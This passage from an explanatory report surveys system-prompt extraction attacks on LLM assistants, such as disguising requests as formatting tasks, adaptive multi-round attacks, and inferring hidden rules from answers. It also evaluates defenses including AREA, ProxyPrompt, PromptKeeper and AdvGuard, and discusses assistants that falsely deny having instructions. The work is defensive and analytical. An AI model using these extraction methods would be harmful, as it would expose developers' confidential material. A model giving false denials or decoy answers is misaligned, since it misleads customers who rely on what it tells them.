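The simple instruction lowered the average by 6 percent and the detailed one by 18 percent. Claude leaked slightly more with the simple instruction than with none, though the difference of 0.016 could easily be chance. The detailed instruction described the kinds of attack that JustAsk was about to use, which a real developer would not know in advance. But 0.587 may overstate what still leaked, because the known prompts resembled the models' usual self-descriptions.

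Results with other attacks vary. When Li and colleagues added a secrecy instruction, their program ExtraHerO recovered less than a third as many keywords. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that such instructions prevent extraction effectively, but its experiments covered only attacks written by hand. In live applications, such instructions have often failed.

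A model may recognize a forbidden request only in its usual form. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, collected 46 system prompts that seven models all protected from direct questions. When the researchers presented a request for the prompt as a formatting task, the models often disclosed protected text. A judge model counted fragments and paraphrases as leaks, so a leak did not necessarily reveal the whole prompt. Having a reasoning model reword the system prompts reduced leaks considerably, even without rules against particular attacks.

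None of these instructions affects an answer about descaling that avoids mentioning the recall. A secrecy instruction may even add a clue. In the experiments with secret numbers, more forceful wordings often made the number easier to recover.

### Whether attention explains the failures

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* proposes an explanation called attention drift, in which the model's attention shifts from the secrecy instruction to the attacker's request as it writes. The researchers studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 secrecy instructions and 200 attacks, which made 200,000 tests per model, and calculated for each reply:

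defense attention ratio = D / (D + A)

Here D is the reply's average attention to a token of the secrecy instruction, and A is its average attention to a token of the attacker's request. The ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded than when it failed, and the difference was already present at the first token of the reply.

The researchers then looked for where in the attention calculation the difference arises. The scores comparing the model's query with each token's key are already slightly higher for the request, which the researchers attribute to the model composing an answer to it. In successful attacks on Llama 2, 1.54 percent of the request's tokens had scores of zero or more, and those scores averaged 0.335. For the instruction's tokens, the figures were 1.39 percent and 0.242.

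Even after exponentiation magnifies them, these small differences in average score would give the request only about 20 percent more attention per token. A much larger gap would have to come from a few tokens with unusually high scores, which the averages don't show.

The paper calls attention drift a "root cause" of leakage in one place and says elsewhere that leakage "correlates with" it, but the measurements support only the correlation. A model that is refusing is likely to refer back to the instruction that tells it to refuse, so high attention to that instruction may be a result of the refusal rather than its cause. Measuring at the first token reduces this problem but does not remove it, because by then the model has already processed the whole request. A causal test would have to change only the attention and measure whether leakage changes.

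### What seven defenses cost, and an eighth

The same researchers designed a defense called AREA, which adds a *soft prompt* after the secrecy instruction. A soft prompt is a short series of trained numbers that the model processes like tokens, although they don't spell out any words. The model's own weights stay the same. Training adjusts the soft prompt to reduce a total of three penalties:

total = a × (too little attention to the instruction) + b × (failure to refuse attacks) + c × (change in ordinary answers)

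The constants a, b and c set the balance between them. AREA therefore trains the model's attention and its refusals at the same time. It could work well even if attention drift were only a side effect, so its success does not show that drift is a cause.

The researchers compared AREA with seven existing defenses, using 50 system prompts, 200 attacks per model and about 100 ordinary questions per prompt. A judge model scored the results from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

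| Defense | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary answers | Similarity to undefended behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Insertion | 6.02 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated Prefix | 5.63 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| Fake Prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Only Local Lookup | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
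| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

The first four defenses, which add text to strengthen the prompt, kept the answers good but let a lot of the prompt leak. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with trained numbers, which stopped almost all leakage but made the answers much worse. The researchers think the answers got worse because a complicated prompt governs more situations than the training questions can cover. For the shop, that could mean an assistant that handles common questions well but fails to apply the rule about returns. PromptKeeper, which checks the model's output, leaked much less on the other two models (about 2.5), but its answer quality there fell to between 4 and 4.5.

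AREA had the best balance on all three models, but it requires training a new soft prompt for each system prompt. Training took about nine minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for PromptObfuscation and SysVec. It also needs access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its model would depend on the provider to do it.

AREA gave weaker protection in the hardest test, in which an attacking program revised its requests for up to 90 rounds and the researchers picked the candidates that had come closest to the true prompt at each step. The similarity of the leaked text to the prompt rose to about 0.67, roughly what ordinary attacks achieved against a secrecy instruction alone. Most of the leaked text was paraphrase. The 0.67 figure is an upper bound because a real attacker could not compare candidates with the true prompt. Reweighting the three penalties restored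 some of the protection.

The third penalty in AREA's training also limits what AREA can protect, because it keeps ordinary answers as close as possible to those of the undefended model. The better AREA works, the more evidence of the hidden instructions those answers retain. The shop's assistant would refuse to recite the recall rule, but its answers would still show that it follows the rule.

### Putting a substitute in the context

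*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) replaces the developer's prompt with an optimized proxy, so the original is no longer in the context for the model to copy. The model must still perform the original task when it runs on the proxy, but any text an attacker extracts must not be enough to reproduce the task or reveal sensitive details.

ProxyPrompt protected 94.7 percent of 264 model and system prompt combinations, while the next best defense protected 42.8 percent. The separate comparison of seven defenses did not include ProxyPrompt, so it doesn't show whether ProxyPrompt avoids the loss of quality that came with PromptObfuscation and SysVec.

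Anyone who extracts the proxy learns little from its text but can still observe the assistant's behavior. A proxy that preserves the shop's task perfectly would also preserve the assistant's silence about the recall, so inferring the rule from ordinary answers would be no harder than before. ProxyPrompt does protect the original prompt's exact wording and details that ordinary answers don't depend on.

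### Filters before and after the model

An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. Zhang and colleagues tested one that looked for any five consecutive words from the prompt, and concluded that such filters are not enough because a model can disclose the content without repeating five words in a row. A filter that compared meanings would catch more, but it would also block good answers, because a shop's prompt is likely to contain its opening hours and returns policy, which the assistant is supposed to tell customers.

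*PromptKeeper* (2024) does more to stop observers from inferring the prompt. Its tests used 16 extraction requests and also ordinary questions such as "How can you help me?", whose answers tend to reflect the prompt. PromptKeeper uses the probabilities of the words in a reply to estimate whether the reply leaks the prompt. If so, the model writes a new reply under a dummy prompt. The new reply gives no evidence about the real prompt unless an observer notices the switch.

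The same step makes PromptKeeper's replies less useful, because a reply written under the dummy prompt doesn't follow the shop's instructions. PromptKeeper replaces many harmless replies too. It assumes that ordinary replies have similar probabilities, but the June 2026 researchers found that the probabilities vary much more than that for replies to open-ended questions.

Other filters check the questions. AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues presented in October 2026, starts with a classifier that scores each question separately and can block it immediately. It also links each question to the most similar earlier one in the session, if they are similar enough, so someone who keeps rewording the same request creates a cluster of linked questions. When a cluster reaches 30 questions and is unusually large and tightly linked, a neural network classifies the pattern of links as extraction or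 as harmless repetition, such as a customer revising a letter.

In streams that mixed attacks with ordinary questions, AdvGuard caught 91 to 100 percent of the attacking questions and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of the ordinary ones. Its biggest advantage was against LeakAgent, an attack in which a trained model writes the questions. AdvGuard caught at least 94 percent of these, while the existing filters PromptGuard and LLM Guard caught about 35 and 71 percent. When Nayan and colleagues let two attacks adapt to AdvGuard's decisions, the attackers' reconstructions contained the full prompt at most 9 percent of the time. The attacks targeted only open models, including the very old GPT-2.

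The overall F1 scores are less reliable. In one test, the paper reports an F1 of 98 with 3.4 percent false alarms, but those error rates would give an F1 of about 87 with the stated mix of one attacking question to nine ordinary ones.

A live shop would also receive far fewer attacks than that. If one question in 1,000 is an attack and the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary questions, about 10 of every 11 blocked questions will be ordinary ones. Those customers can lose more than one answer, because AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session once it has flagged a cluster.

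AdvGuard is not designed to stop people from inferring hidden instructions from ordinary answers. None of the four attacks in the main test works this way, and the program never reads the model's replies. It might detect someone who asks the same ordinary question dozens of times in one session, but that person could spread the questions over several accounts, a case that Nayan and colleagues exclude.

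### Leaving secrets out of the prompt

A developer can also write the prompt on the assumption that outsiders will read it. OWASP, a security organization known for its lists of common software risks, currently advises this. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models on August 3. The 2025 edition had an entry called "System Prompt Leakage". According to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from a security training company, the new edition renames it "Hidden Context Exposure" and extends it to tool descriptions, retrieved policies and other text that users aren't supposed to see. The entry also covers text that an attacker infers or reconstructs, as well as text that the model recites.

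OWASP tells developers to assume that people can discover hidden context, to keep passwords and access keys out of it, and never to rely on it alone to control what people may do (SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP). SecureFlag adds that developers should give the model only the tools each task needs and limit how fast anyone can send questions. It says a leak can be anything from harmless to critical, depending on what the developer put in the context.

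For example, the developer whose travel planner leaked its key for the map service Amap could have kept the key in the application's own software, which would have added it to each request to Amap. The model would never have received the key, so its replies could not have depended on it, and neither extraction nor inference could have recovered it. Similarly, the shop's order system should check that an order belongs to the customer who asks about it, so that an attacker who learns the name of the lookup tool gains very little.

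This is the only measure here that completely blocks extraction and inference without making the answers worse. It works for keys, passwords and access rules, which ordinary software can handle, but not for an instruction that has to influence what the model writes, like the one about the recall.

### What companies publish

Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic publishes those for its Claude website and mobile apps, and xAI publishes Grok's, including the text it adds when developers connect directly.

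OpenAI and Google disclose less about their main products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* does not include the system messages that ChatGPT receives, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that neither company was transparent about its system prompts. But both have released the source code of a programming assistant, including its prompt. OpenAI also excludes this kind of problem from its rewards for reporting security bugs. Its policy, quoted in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, describes model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

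A published prompt is useful only if it is complete and readers know which product it belongs to. Grok's published prompt was incomplete in July 2025, and uncertainty about the product was part of the difficulty with the Fable 5.2 file. Publication still gives outsiders the exact text that a test like Prompt Detective requires.

### Whether to keep a prompt confidential

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep prompts secret, since a rival can use a prompt to copy the product and an attacker can use it to get around the product's defenses. Zheng and colleagues describe extraction as reconnaissance for later attacks, and publishing a prompt would give everyone the same information without the effort of extracting it.

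The main argument for disclosure is that secrecy works better against ordinary customers, who pose the least threat and accept the first refusal, than against determined attackers, who can try hundreds of requests. Zheng and colleagues conclude that current technology cannot keep prompts secret. Given ProxyPrompt's results, that is too strong for exact wording, but it is close to true for any rule that visibly shapes common answers.

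These arguments apply to different parts of the shop's prompt. Customers have little need to know what tone or list format the shop tells its assistant to use. But they have a strong interest in knowing that it won't discuss a recall, because they may take its silence as a sign that the kettle is safe. The shop could publish the list of subjects its assistant avoids and keep the rest of the prompt private.

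### Refusing and denying

A company can keep its prompt confidential without misleading anyone about whether it exists. If a customer asks a shop's assistant for its instructions and it replies that it can't share them, the customer doesn't learn what they say but knows they exist and can ask the shop about them. If the assistant replies that it has no instructions, it has told the customer something false.

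Some defenses refuse openly. AREA trains the model to give a fixed refusal, and AdvGuard notifies the user that it has denied the request. Others can mislead the user. If PromptKeeper flags a reply that describes the shop's instructions, the customer may instead get a description of the dummy prompt. Someone who extracts a ProxyPrompt substitute may mistake it for the developer's own words, just as an observer could mistake the decoy word in a story for the secret. These defenses can mislead a worried kettle owner as well as an attacker, because both may ask the same question.

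False answers also make true ones less useful. A decoy that a model repeats every time would easily pass a consistency check. Claude Opus 4.5 may well have been right when it denied having a verbatim document to reveal, but a customer can believe such a denial only if products don't give false denials.
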